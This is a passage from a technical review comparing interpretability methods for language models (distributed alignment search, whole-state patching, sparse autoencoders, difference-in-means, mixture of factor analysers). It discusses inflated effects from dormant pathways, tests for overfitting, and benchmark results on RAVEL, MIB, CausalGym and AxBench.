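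The same thing happens in one of CausalGym's case studies. Arora and colleagues used DAS to trace how Pythia-1B carries the negation in "No" through the sentence to predict "any". They inferred that the information moves to "that", then to "has", then to the main verb, and whole-state patching confirms this route. But from layer 6 to layer 8, DAS still finds at least the total effect at "No", while patching the whole state there gives at most 0.06 of it. Fixing attention removes at least 97% of the DAS effect. By itself, the DAS map would also have supported a claim that the model was still using "No" in these layers.

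### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect beside the whole state's. In their procedure, researchers first measure the whole state's effect at the same site, allowing for its combination with one other part of the sentence. They then divide the learned effect by the whole state's effect and, if the ratio is reliably above one, attribute the excess to the direction selected by the objective. If the whole state has no positive effect, researchers should not take a learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site. They should also repeat the learned patch with attention fixed. The check takes at most five patched runs per test pair and no further training.

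These are their results for the film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, as multiples of the total effect:

| Site | DAS | Whole state | DAS with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 0.01 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

At "sweet" in layer 2, patching the DAS direction has a smaller effect than patching the whole state. This isn't a flaw in DAS, since one direction need not carry everything the site contributes. Attention explains the excess over the whole-state effect at "cherished", but it can't explain any of the excess at the readout because no layers come after it.

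### What accuracy scores can show

Accuracy can't show that a learned intervention has a stronger effect than patching the whole state when patching already produces the right answer every time. If patching produces the right answer half the time, the stronger effect can turn failures into successes.

Tanyel and Ayvaz counted a patch as accurate if it made the source's answer more probable than the base's. At the readout, cross-entropy DAS had an effect above the total in 1,103 cases. It was significantly more accurate than patching the whole state in 555 of these and less accurate in 13. The difference was typically only a few points. Median accuracy ranged across models from 96% to 100% for DAS and from 93% to 97% for patching the whole state.

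Training with the squared error gave medians of 86% to 94%, below the whole state's effect, perhaps because one direction cannot match the total effect on every pair. Comparing the two losses would therefore overstate how much accuracy DAS gains from exceeding the whole state's effect.

In earlier layers, DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 sites, and was significantly more accurate at 8,800 of them. Median accuracy was 33% for DAS and 16% for the whole state. At many of these sites the whole state carries little of the answer, which leaves plenty of room for a trained direction to do better.

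This suggests a rough test on MIB. Scores averaged over layers include many weak sites, while a score at the best layer is more likely to come from a strong one. If DAS leads SAE features mainly because of its excess at weak sites, its lead should shrink at the best layer. For the answer letter in Gemma-2, the lead shrinks from 22 points on average to 7 at the best layer. On the city tasks it does not shrink, with DAS ahead by 8 to 11 points on average and by 7 to 13 at the best layer. The test is imperfect because the city scores also include prompts where the answer should stay the same, so the layer with the best score may not be the one where the whole state transfers the most. Still, these results don't support the idea that weak sites produce the lead on cities.

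Tanyel and Ayvaz tested no sparse autoencoders, and an SAE mask could have an excess too. Correcting the gap between DAS and SAE scores therefore requires estimating the excess for both methods.

### Training towards the source's whole distribution

Concept Distributed Alignment Search (CDAS) uses the same intervention as DAS but a different training objective. DAS trains towards one answer, though a model might reasonably call a country "the U.S.", "the United States" or "America". CDAS instead compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens after the patch with those in the source run. Its loss, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical, so it gives no reward for making the answer more probable than it was in the source run.

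Training with the CDAS loss removes most of the excess effect at the readout. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that directions trained this way had a median effect there of 0.91 to 1.06 times the total effect, depending on the model. In earlier layers, CDAS still had a significant effect at 3,720 of the 4,630 sites where patching the whole state had no significant positive effect. The loss trains directions to match the source's final output, whether or not the site contributes to that output.

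In *Concept Distributed Alignment Search for Faithful Representation Steering*, Bao (2026) tested CDAS on three of MIB's tasks with Gemma-2 2B. Each cell below gives the average accuracy over layers, then the accuracy at the best layer. The CDAS figures are Bao's, and the others come from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark.

| Variable and task | CDAS | DAS | Learned mask | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
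| Answer letter, colours | 89 / 95 | 95 / 97 | 84 / 99 | 61 / 100 |
| Answer letter, science | 93 / 97 | 88 / 94 | 82 / 99 | 63 / 100 |
| Answer position, colours | 63 / 77 | 77 / 93 | 63 / 84 | 44 / 77 |
| Answer position, science | 42 / 61 | 76 / 88 | 63 / 80 | 43 / 74 |
| Carry, arithmetic | 27 / 31 | 31 / 35 | 32 / 44 | 29 / 35 |

CDAS does about as well as DAS on the answer letter and much worse on its position. Bao explains the low position scores by what CDAS is trained to match. In the earlier example, the swap should produce "B", but the source run gives nearly all its probability to "F", so CDAS trains towards the wrong output. It does better on position when the two questions differ only in the order of their options, which is the case where the source's own answer is also the desired one. The low position scores are therefore not evidence that DAS's scores are inflated. Bao now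 presents CDAS as a method for steering a model's output and no longer as a way to locate internal variables.

The answer letter is more informative because the source's answer is always the desired one there. CDAS stays close to DAS without any reward for overshooting, so DAS's high accuracy does not seem to depend on that reward. But CDAS can also move the answer towards the source's in layers where patching the whole state does not, so the result does not show that the letter is already present in those layers. The results also come from a blog post and cover only one small model.

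### States that ordinary inputs never produce

An intervention can put a network into a state that no real input would cause. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz's summary, *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Satchel Grant and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of such divergence. Harmless divergence lies in directions that don't affect behaviour. Pernicious divergence activates hidden pathways and can change what the network does.

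In the toy network with three hidden units, the patch along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ has both a harmless and a pernicious effect. It leaves the first unit at 3 and the third at 1, although the two are always equal in ordinary runs. This mismatch is harmless because the output doesn't depend on the first unit. The patch also raises the second unit, which is pernicious because it changes the output.

The distance a patch moves the state can't distinguish the two kinds of divergence. Patching along any set of perpendicular directions moves the state no further than the distance between the base and source states, so even a patch that opens a hidden pathway can look small. Whole-state patching inserts a state that a real input produced, although the surrounding tokens still come from the base run and the combination may be unusual. Tanyel and Ayvaz see the behavioural signs of pernicious divergence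 at the 4,300 sites where DAS had a significant effect but patching the whole state had no significant positive effect.

A direction can produce a large excess even when it is the right variable, as the residual-stream direction in the indirect-object circuit did. Tanyel and Ayvaz say that their check measures the size of an effect and does not establish whether the patched direction is the variable's own. A rotation for countries might likewise contain the direction the model uses, along with something that strengthens its effect. Retraining the rotation on country prompts, with the squared error aimed at the site's own effect, would show how much of its Cause score depends on the excess. This test would be less informative about the Iso score, where DAS had most of its advantage in GPT-2 small.

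## Tests of overfitting: held-out data, arbitrary labels and untrained networks

Overfitting can mean two things for a trained rotation. The rotation may memorise its training examples and fail on new ones. Or it may learn a shortcut, a shift that produces the desired answer on old and new examples alike, even though the network doesn't produce the answer that way itself. Testing on held-out data detects memorisation but not shortcuts.

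The MLP direction that Makelov and colleagues trained in the indirect-object circuit is a shortcut. It worked on new names and a new sentence template, but most of its effect came from variation that $W_{out}$ discards. They trained and tested each of their factual-recall directions on a single pair of facts, so these directions could have succeeded through memorisation alone.

Tanyel and Ayvaz express the difference in a short formula. Let $e_c(W)$ be the average effect of patching the subspace $W$ on pairs that involve city $c$. It splits into two parts,

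$$e_c(W) = s(W) + r_c(W),$$

where $s$ is the average over all cities and $r_c$ is whatever is peculiar to city $c$. If a researcher trains $W$ on some cities and tests it on others from the same population, the $r_c$ terms average out to zero, and the test estimates $s$. But $s$ includes everything that the cities have in common, and a shortcut that works for every city is part of it. Testing on more unseen cities gives a more precise estimate of $s$ without separating the shortcut from the rest.

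Memorisation can therefore inflate a test score only if the test reuses something from training, such as the same cities in different pairs. If the test examples are entirely new, memorisation more likely lowers the score, because quirks learned from the training cities add noise on the test cities.

### More parameters than examples

A DAS swap depends only on the subspace, not on which perpendicular directions are used to describe it. A $k$-dimensional subspace of a $D$-dimensional state therefore has $k(D-k)$ free parameters. This count is zero for whole-state patching ($k = D$), where there is no subspace to learn, and largest when $k = D/2$.

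| Experiment | State size | Directions | Free parameters | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalGym, Pythia-14m | 128 | 1 | 127 | 400 |
| CausalGym, Pythia-6.9b | 4,096 | 1 | 4,095 | 400 |
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small MLP | 3,072 | 1 | 3,071 | Several hundred |
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small MLP | 3,072 | 100 | 297,200 | Several hundred |
| MIB multiple choice, half of Llama-3.1's state | 4,096 | 2,048 | 4,194,304 | Roughly 300 |

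In the last row, DAS has about 14,000 parameters for every training example. This makes memorisation possible, but how much occurs also depends on the training. In CausalGym, Arora and colleagues made a single pass over the 400 examples, in 100 steps of four examples each. Half of the examples repeat the other half with base and source swapped, so each pair of sentences is used only twice. They also redrew any test example containing a sentence that had appeared in training.

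Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions for one pass and for ten. The directions' effect on test pairs was slightly larger after ten passes, whereas it should have fallen if they were gradually memorising their training pairs. At the readout, cross-entropy DAS trained for one pass had 0.76 to 0.97 of the largest effect that a search found for any single direction, depending on the model. After ten passes, the range was 0.81 to 0.98.

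They also varied the size of the subspace. In tasks with two possible answers, DAS with 64 directions had 0.97 to 1.00 times the effect on the test pairs that DAS with one direction had. So adding 63 directions barely reduced the effect and did not improve it.

Tasks with more than two answers show what memorisation would look like. In most of these tasks, the 16-dimensional subspace with the largest first-order effect on a set of pairs beats the best single direction by a wide margin when both are measured on those same pairs. The median margin is 0.36 to 1.74 times the total effect, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz chose the subspace on the training pairs and measured it on the test pairs, the margin was between −0.02 and 0.05. For trained DAS, it was between −0.02 and 0.02. A larger subspace can therefore find a large effect that is specific to particular pairs, and testing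 on separate pairs removes almost all of it.

These measurements cover only the readout and at most 64 directions, so they may not hold for 2,048 directions in a middle layer. They suggest, however, that a rotation's parameter count is a poor guide to how much it memorises.

### New templates, prompts and constructions

The excess over whole-state patching mostly persists on new examples. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated their readout experiment with several kinds of test set and counted the combinations of task and model in which the effect of DAS exceeded the total effect. As before, DAS could exceed the total effect only where a search found some direction whose effect did.

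| Test set | Cases where an excess was possible | Cases where DAS had one |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects with two names, five unseen templates | 13 | 13 |
| RAVEL, unseen prompts | 224 | 223 |
| Grammar tasks, no sentences shared with training | 196 | 172 |
| Grammar tasks, test pairs of a different construction | 97 of 210 | 90 |
| Sentiment, trained on film reviews and tested on other templates | 60 of 121 | 54 |

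Some of the grammar tasks originally had a few pairs in both the training and test sets. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the two worst-affected tasks without any overlap, and 25 of 28 cases had the same outcome, so leaked test pairs were not producing the result. Of the other three cases, two moved towards an excess and one moved away from it.

The RAVEL row is most relevant to the city benchmarks, because new prompts are one of the two things that Huang and colleagues held out. It shows an excess in 223 of 224 cases, so good performance on new prompts is no evidence against an inflated effect, though it is still good evidence against memorised prompts.

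In the last two rows, where the test pairs came from another construction or template, an excess was no longer possible in more than half of the cases. The median effect of DAS dropped to 0.45 times the total effect on the grammar tasks and 0.83 times on sentiment. The excess may partly have been a quirk of the training templates, but the useful part of the direction evidently became less effective too, at least on the grammar tasks. The model may rely on somewhat different directions in different constructions. A harder test set therefore lowers inflated scores, but the drop doesn't measure how much of the original score was inflation.

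### Arbitrary labels

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to address a similar problem in probing, where researchers train a classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from a model's states. The labels in a control task are arbitrary, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which input has which label. If a probe does well on both the control and the real task, its success on the real task is little evidence about the model.

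In CausalGym's version, Arora and colleagues instead kept the two classes of sentence and changed only the words the model should produce. In the gender task, for example, the patched model should output "dog" instead of "he" and "give" instead of "she". They trained DAS on these labels and subtracted its score from the score on the real task to get its selectivity.

A direction can score well on this control without memorising anything. The model's state differs between "John" and "Jane", and the direction only has to connect that difference to the choice between "dog" and "give". The network's normal predictions don't require that connection. Because the test sentences are new, a high control score means that DAS has found a shortcut, very likely through the same geometry as a dormant-pathway effect.

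DAS fits arbitrary labels well. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model it scores 9.95, but its selectivity is only 2.48, compared with 3.79 for a linear probe and 2.85 for the difference of average states. Tanyel and Ayvaz used the published tables to compare the selectivity of DAS and whole-state patching on each task. The median ratio of the two selectivities ranges from 0.52 to 1.70 across the nine model sizes, and DAS is more selective only in the two smallest models.

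Some individual results from those two models show how uneven the picture is. All figures are log odds, as in CausalGym's main scores.

| Task and model | DAS score | DAS selectivity | Whole-state score | Whole-state selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 29 tasks, 14m | 3.94 | 1.84 | 1.40 | 1.58 |
| Average of 29 tasks, 31m | 5.82 | 2.75 | 2.44 | 2.63 |
| "No … any" against "The … some", 31m | 5.16 | 0.66 | 2.09 | 1.93 |
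| "What the young man did/ate was", 31m | 12.54 | 5.58 | 4.12 | 7.92 |
| "No … ever" against "The … never", 14m | 5.50 | 1.13 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Subtracting the control score removes almost all of the DAS score on "any" and "some", but little of the score for whole-state patching. We would expect this if DAS owed its lead to shortcuts. On "ever" and "never", however, DAS keeps a selectivity of 1.13, about nine times that of whole-state patching, in a task that the model gets wrong more often than right. Subtracting a control score evidently does not remove every shortcut.

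The figures for "did" and "ate" raise another problem. Subtracting the control nearly doubles the score of whole-state patching, which can happen only if the patch pushes the wrong way on the control labels. A likely reason is that "give" is a verb, and verbs fit after "What the young man did was" much better than after "What the young man ate was". If the control paired "give" with "ate", it was asking for the opposite of what the model already prefers. The arbitrary labels are then not quite arbitrary, and the comparison flatters whole-state patching on such tasks. (The swapped token positions in the released code could also have affected this row, though not the negation tasks.)

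Even with perfectly neutral labels, selectivity would not measure how much of a score is inflated. Suppose DAS finds the direction the network uses for grammatical number and gets a score of 4, and a second direction, trained on "dog" and "give", also gets 4. The selectivity is zero, even though the network does use the first direction. Low selectivity means that the score alone is weak evidence of a mechanism in the network, since DAS could have got a similar score without one.

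The same idea would work on the city benchmarks, where it could distinguish shortcuts from memorisation. A researcher could swap the country names consistently, so that a patch from any Japanese city should produce "Peru", and test on unseen cities. If DAS succeeded on those cities, that would show it had found a shortcut. Giving each city its own random country would leave nothing to generalise, so success on the training cities would show memorisation. Training an SAE mask on the same labels would show whether DAS is more capable of either than the SAE mask.

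### Untrained networks

An untrained network has no learned variables to find, so any success on one must come from the method. Arora and colleagues followed two grammar tasks through the training of Pythia-1b and found that DAS had an effect at every checkpoint, including the first, when the weights were still random. Wu and colleagues had earlier reported the same for a variant of DAS in their 2023 work on Alpaca.

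Geometry helps explain how DAS can work in an untrained network. Even with random weights, "No" and "The" lead to different states, and moving the state in some direction changes the output. Without training, there is no reason to expect that direction to line up with the difference between the states. Two random vectors with 2,048 coordinates, the size of Pythia-1b's state, typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. They are almost perpendicular, so patching the whole state has very little effect on the preferred answer. By the formula for a single pair, patching the best direction could then have about 23 times the effect of patching the whole state. This rough calculation treats both vectors as random, but it shows that DAS doesn't need a trained mechanism to find a direction that affects the output for a single pair.

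The directions that Makelov and colleagues found in an MLP with random weights are narrower evidence and therefore more telling. Only that MLP was untrained. The rest of GPT-2 small was intact, including the heads that write the position signal and the heads that read it. There is no reason to expect such a direction to fail on new names, because the signal that enters the MLP is the same for all names.

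If DAS scores no better in the trained network than in a random, untrained one, its score is not evidence of anything learned. But even a large improvement over this baseline may partly reflect shortcuts, because training also changes how strongly the output responds to the states. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that neither this baseline nor a control task tests whether the trained network itself passes the effect through the site in question.

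### Non-linear maps and the limits of linearity

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) reports the most striking result in randomly initialised models, an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% using non-linear alignment maps. An alignment map is a function that turns a model's state into the coordinates that an intervention swaps. DAS uses a rotation as its map, but the definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind these experiments, doesn't require the map to be linear.

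A flexible enough map can do computation that the network does not do. It can compute the answer from the source's state, store it in the coordinates to be swapped, and then produce a patched state that makes the network output that answer. The network only needs to give different inputs different internal states and to have some state that leads to the right output. This leads to the dilemma of the title. Researchers who insist on linear maps may miss variables that a model stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, success may become almost meaningless.

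The 80% figure counts against the non-linear featurizers in the 2025 shared task more than against plain DAS, whose rotation is linear and cannot compute much. But linearity is not enough to prevent shortcuts, since the halfway directions in the residual stream are ordinary directions. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Sutter and colleagues report that a linear map can sometimes reach an interchange intervention accuracy higher than the network's own accuracy, and suggest that such a map may also be learning the task.

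Accuracy above the network's own is a warning sign of overfitting, because a patch that made the network treat the base as the source should also reproduce the network's mistakes. It doesn't prove overfitting, since a rotation might carry over the right variable without whatever else was causing the mistakes.

The city scores show no such sign. Llama2-7B completes 97% of RAVEL's city prompts correctly, while DAS produces the intended answer in 73% of cases on unseen cities and multi-task DAS in 57%. In MIB, DAS scores only 64 for country in Llama-3.1. If a rotation with a million or more parameters could write any answer into the state, even for unseen cities, these scores should be much higher. Having many possible answers seems to limit shortcuts, as it did in the indirect-object task with twenty names. It doesn't rule them out, and a score of 64 could still be somewhat inflated.

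Restricting the search would do more to prevent shortcuts than linearity does. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate the effect of limiting DAS, in a 2,048-dimensional state, to an eight-dimensional subspace spanned by the variable's direction and seven random ones. When the change in the state and the gradient are 80 degrees apart, a freely chosen direction can have 3.38 times the effect of the whole state, but one chosen within the subspace can have only about 1.03 times. However, building such a subspace requires knowing the variable's direction beforehand.

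A wider state gives the search more room but doesn't always produce a larger excess. From Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen2.5-7B, the state grows from 896 to 3,584 dimensions. The ratio of the DAS effect to the total effect rose by a median of 29% on CausalGym's tasks and fell by 1% on RAVEL's. These figures have no error bars, and the RAVEL examples differ between models, so they only suggest that shortcuts for facts do not grow simply because DAS has more parameters.

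### How many points are at stake

Memorisation can't explain most of the gap on cities, because multi-task DAS outscores the SAE features by about 20 points on RAVEL's Disentangle score when tested on unseen cities.

Across all five kinds of entity, the lead is about 7 points larger when the entities appeared in training, which roughly indicates how much familiarity may help DAS. This estimate is loose because the two settings also differ in whether the prompt templates are new. Not all of it is an artefact, as the unseen verbs illustrate.

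Chaudhary and Geiger's comparison in GPT-2 small is more vulnerable to overfitting, because most of its test cities will also have appeared in training. If familiarity with the cities raised DAS's score by 7 points there too, its lead over the best SAE would fall from between 21 and 26 points to between 14 and 19. This is a guess by analogy, and a test on cities left out of training would measure the effect directly.

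The answer-position task in MIB has the most parameters per example, and it is also where DAS has its largest leads, 26 and 28 points. With 50 test questions, the standard error of such a difference is about 8 points, assuming the questions are independent. Chance variation in the test set is therefore unlikely to explain leads this large, and memorising the training questions would not help on the test questions unless the two sets were very similar.

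Shortcuts could account for more of DAS's lead, and no held-out set limits how much. If they inflated multi-task DAS's Cause score by 20 points, the size of the excess seen in the indirect-object circuit, they would explain about half of its overall lead on RAVEL's unseen cities. If they supplied its entire 33-point lead on Cause, DAS would still be about 4 points ahead overall because of its better Iso score.

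An excess that large seems unlikely for multi-task DAS. In a prompt such as "Paris is in the country of", the city comes before the question, so the patched state cannot depend on which attribute the question is about. The same patch has to change the answer to "Japan" when the question is about the country and leave it as "French" when the question is about the language. To do both, a shortcut would need a direction that later layers treat as the country but not as the language, even though cities do not ordinarily differ along it.

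## Tests of sparse autoencoders that involve no trained rotation

Difference-in-means finds a direction for a concept by subtracting a model's average state on inputs that lack the concept from its average state on inputs that contain it. This calculation doesn't use the model's response to a patch, so the method can't optimize for a dormant pathway as DAS can. It is also unlikely to find one by accident. If all the inputs have the same value along a dormant direction, both averages have that value too, and their difference has no component along it. When a method like this outscores SAE features, its lead needs an explanation other than dormant pathways.

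Most of these tests use different tasks from the city benchmarks, so they are better evidence about the general quality of SAE features than about the size of DAS's lead on RAVEL.

### Averages in the indirect-object circuit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, returned to the circuit in which they had found the dormant-pathway effect. They described each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and which of the two comes first. They then approximated the state at a site as the overall average plus one vector for each attribute. The vector for "Mary" as the indirect object, for example, is

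$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}\big[a \mid \text{indirect object is Mary}\big] - \mathbb{E}[a],$$

where $a$ is the state. To change Mary to Alex, they subtract $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and add $u_{\text{Alex}}$. The result is a small dictionary of features computed from labels, with no training on the model's answers.

Their editing test compares each edit with whole-state patching, which inserts the real state from a prompt that differs only in the edited attribute. They count an edit as accurate if both interventions lead to the same next word, so an edit doesn't score higher for pushing the answer further than the real state would. They edit whole groups of attention heads that share a role in the circuit, because single heads have weak effects.

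For an SAE, Makelov and colleagues remove one active feature and add one that is active on the other prompt. They pick the pair that brings the state closest to the real one, so the choice doesn't depend on the model's answer either. In a second version, they pick the features whose activity best matches the attribute. Both versions have a loophole, because an SAE with about 100,000 features could devote one to every combination of names and order, and swapping that feature would replace everything at once. They therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction the removed feature accounted for.

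SAEs with the standard reconstruction and sparsity loss did much worse than the conditional averages. Two newer designs, gated SAEs and top-K SAEs, came close to the averages, especially when any active feature could be swapped. Gated SAEs compute whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active, and top-K SAEs are the kind Gao and colleagues trained. An SAE whose dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values did far worse, so the learned features matter.

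But the newer SAEs had favourable conditions. Makelov and colleagues trained them only on indirect-object prompts and allowed the top-K SAEs three active features per state, matching the number of attributes. Standard SAEs trained on general web text did even worse than those trained on the task. The result for the newer SAEs shows that SAEs can match a supervised dictionary in a narrow domain. It doesn't show that the SAEs in the city benchmarks should have done so, because they were also trained on broader text.

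Two smaller experiments also had mixed results. In one, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1712 to the year 17" with a later year. Swapping only two features of an SAE trained on the task gave the same prediction as patching the real states 90% of the time, compared with 38% when nothing was changed.

The other experiment used a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, and SAEs trained on the same stories. Each prompt mentions a child's favourite animal and favourite sport, and ends with "really loved both". Makelov and colleagues edited the residual stream at "both" to change the animal, then checked whether the model ranked the new animal above five others. Replacing the whole state with a real one succeeded on 77% of prompts, and editing with conditional averages succeeded on 73%. Editing with the averages lowered accuracy on the sport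 only from 86% to 83%. Swapping up to eight SAE features did worse than the averages. This comparison doesn't use DAS, and the averages do slightly worse than replacing the whole state, so an inflated reference score can't explain the SAEs' shortfall. But the SAEs represented each state with 32 or 64 active features, and eight may have been too few to represent the animal.

### How reconstruction can lose an important direction

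An SAE can reconstruct a model's states well and still lose what matters most for an answer. Suppose, for example, that a state has two coordinates, which are 10 and 0 on half of the inputs and 0 and 1 on the other half. Each unit of the first coordinate adds 0.1 to the log odds of some answer, and each unit of the second adds 3, so the first contributes 1 when it is active and the second contributes 3.

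Now train an SAE with the standard loss, squared error plus $\lambda$ times the total activation, and set $\lambda = 2$. If a feature represents the second coordinate with activation $f$, the loss on those inputs is

$$(1-f)^2 + 2f = 1 + f^2,$$

which is lowest when $f = 0$. The SAE does best by never using the feature. For the first coordinate, the loss is $(10-f)^2 + 2f$, which is lowest when $f = 9$. The trained SAE has a squared error of 1 on every input, or about 2% of the average squared length of the states. By the usual measure it is a good SAE, but it has lost the coordinate with three times the effect on the answer. No mask can then select that coordinate, however well it is trained.

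With a weaker penalty of $\lambda = 1$, the second coordinate shrinks only to half its strength. Top-K SAEs have no penalty on activation, but they can also favor the larger feature. If the dictionary has room for only one of the two, including the first reduces the squared error by 100 where it is active, compared with 1 for the second.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. One name mover head's queries (the vectors that determine where it attends) contain both the indirect object's name and the subject's. Removing either name from the queries changes the model's logit difference by about 0.5, so both matter. They trained SAEs with four dictionary sizes and four penalty strengths. In the best case, 85% of the indirect-object names had a reasonably well-matched feature, but only 10% of the subject names did.

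The vectors for the subject names are slightly shorter. To test whether length was the cause, the researchers shrank the indirect-object vectors in the states and trained new SAEs. The more they shrank those vectors, the more subject names got their own feature. The experiment changed the size of one signal directly, so it is good evidence that a larger signal can crowd out a smaller one of similar causal importance.

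SAEs can also spread a variable across many features without losing it. In the same head, the order of the two names has only two values, yet the SAEs often split it into ten or more features, each active on a small group of prompts with no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues reproduced the splitting in a toy model with two clusters of states, where an SAE with enough features can achieve a lower training loss than the natural two-feature solution. This holds for any strength of the sparsity penalty, even with unlimited data. A learned mask could in principle select all of these features, which an edit limited to two features could not do.

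However, the reconstruction loss may not be the main problem on the city tasks. Apollo's two SAEs were trained with an output-based loss term that should have discouraged them from dropping a direction with a large effect, yet they scored lowest of the four SAEs that Chaudhary and Geiger tested at layer 5. Other flaws in the training of Apollo's SAEs may have hidden any benefit from this term.

Deng, Jin and colleagues propose a different problem for SAEs in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*. They hypothesise that the residual stream contains a component that occupies few dimensions, is active on most inputs and matters to the model's computation, but is unsuited to a sparse dictionary. They train a small linear map alongside the SAE to absorb it. A rotation could capture a variable stored partly in such a component, but an SAE would have difficulty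 doing so, even if the component varied a great deal.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on a much broader set of concepts. It used two layers each of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer drawn from published descriptions of features in Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for these models. The 144 training examples for each concept combined passages expressing it, written by a language model, with ordinary responses.

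The first task is detection, in which each method scores passages by how strongly they express a concept. The results below use AUROC, the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Detection involves no intervention, so a dormant pathway can't raise any method's score.

In the second task, steering, the researchers add a multiple of the method's direction to the residual stream while the model answers an instruction. A language model then grades the answer from 0 to 2 on the concept's presence, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so it is low if any one grade is low.

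| Method | What determines the direction | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | Labelled states | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Labelled states | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | Desired outputs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | Reconstruction, then labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Supervised steering vector | Desired outputs | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| SAE feature chosen by description | Reconstruction | 0.695 | 0.165 |
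| Word counts | Labelled text | 0.914 | – |
| Prompting | – | 0.929 | 0.894 |

These are averages over the four layers. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction to make responses containing the concept more likely.

Most of the large gap in detection comes from the choice of feature. Using the training labels to pick the best feature in the dictionary raises the SAE's score from 0.695 to 0.917, which closes nine-tenths of the gap with difference-in-means. So a suitable feature usually existed, but the published description led to the wrong one or described the right one badly. Wu and colleagues agree that poor descriptions are partly responsible, noting that they tend to concern particular words and miss more abstract patterns. However, simple word counts score 0.914, so a feature could do well here by responding to a few telltale words.

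In steering, difference-in-means leads the SAE by 0.074 and wins about 59% of their concept-by-concept comparisons. This lead can't come from training on outputs, because difference-in-means isn't trained on them. (The researchers chose the steering strength from graded answers, but they did so for every method.) ReFT-r1, which is trained on outputs, leads the SAE by 0.378. That training may find better directions or may exploit dormant ones, and the steering scores can't distinguish the two. Training on outputs isn't enough for a high score, though, since the supervised steering vector is also trained on them and comes last.

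Using labels to choose an SAE feature greatly improves detection but slightly lowers the steering score. A feature can respond reliably to a concept in the text without doing much to produce that concept. For this reason, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov argued in 2025 that researchers should choose features for steering by their effect on the model's output. They found that discarding features with little effect made SAEs competitive with supervised methods. In AxBench, the SAE's steering score would have to rise by about 45% to match difference-in-means and more than triple to match ReFT-r1.

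On RAVEL, the attribute classifier may likewise have selected SAE features that detect a country well but barely affect the answer. MIB's masks are trained on the model's output, so they can discard such features.

### An unsupervised method close to DAS

A different kind of dictionary comes close to DAS on the city tasks. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied a classical statistical model, the mixture of factor analysers (MFA), to the states of Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B. An SAE builds every state from one global list of directions. MFA instead divides the space of states into regions and gives each region its own centre and a few directions of variation. A state $x$ in region $k$ is

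$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region, the columns of $W_k$ are its directions, $z$ gives the position along them and $\epsilon$ is noise. Training makes the observed states as probable as possible under the model and uses neither labels nor outputs.

Shafran and colleagues tested MFA on MIB by training a mask over its components, with the desired outputs as targets, much as the benchmark does for SAEs. The table gives accuracies at the best layer. All columns except MFA come from Mueller and colleagues, and their values differ by up to two points from the shared-task baselines given earlier.

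| Variable and model | SAE features | MFA | Mask on neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma-2 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Language, Gemma-2 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Country, Gemma-2 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Continent, Llama-3.1 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Language, Llama-3.1 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Country, Llama-3.1 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Answer position, Gemma-2 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
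| Answer position, Llama-3.1 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

Averaged over the six city rows, DAS outscores the SAE by 10.7 points and MFA outscores it by 8.3, about three-quarters as much. MFA learned its directions without using any outputs, and although its mask did use them, so did the SAE's. Taken at face value, the small gap between DAS and MFA would therefore count against dormant pathways as the main explanation for DAS's lead and suggest that SAEs represent cities poorly.

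A higher score for MFA would not show that sparse dictionaries are the wrong kind of model, because the two methods were trained on different data. Shafran and colleagues fitted MFA to the benchmark's own training prompts, using only 25 or 50 regions for the cities, and reported the best of several settings. The SAEs had to represent all kinds of text. Training SAEs on the task seems to have helped them considerably in the indirect-object circuit, and it might help here too. The obvious comparison is between MFA and a top-K SAE trained on the same city prompts.

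The division into regions doesn't seem to explain MFA's score on cities either. Plain factor analysis, which treats all the states as one region, matched MFA there. Factor analysis did far worse on answer position, scoring about 35% in both models.

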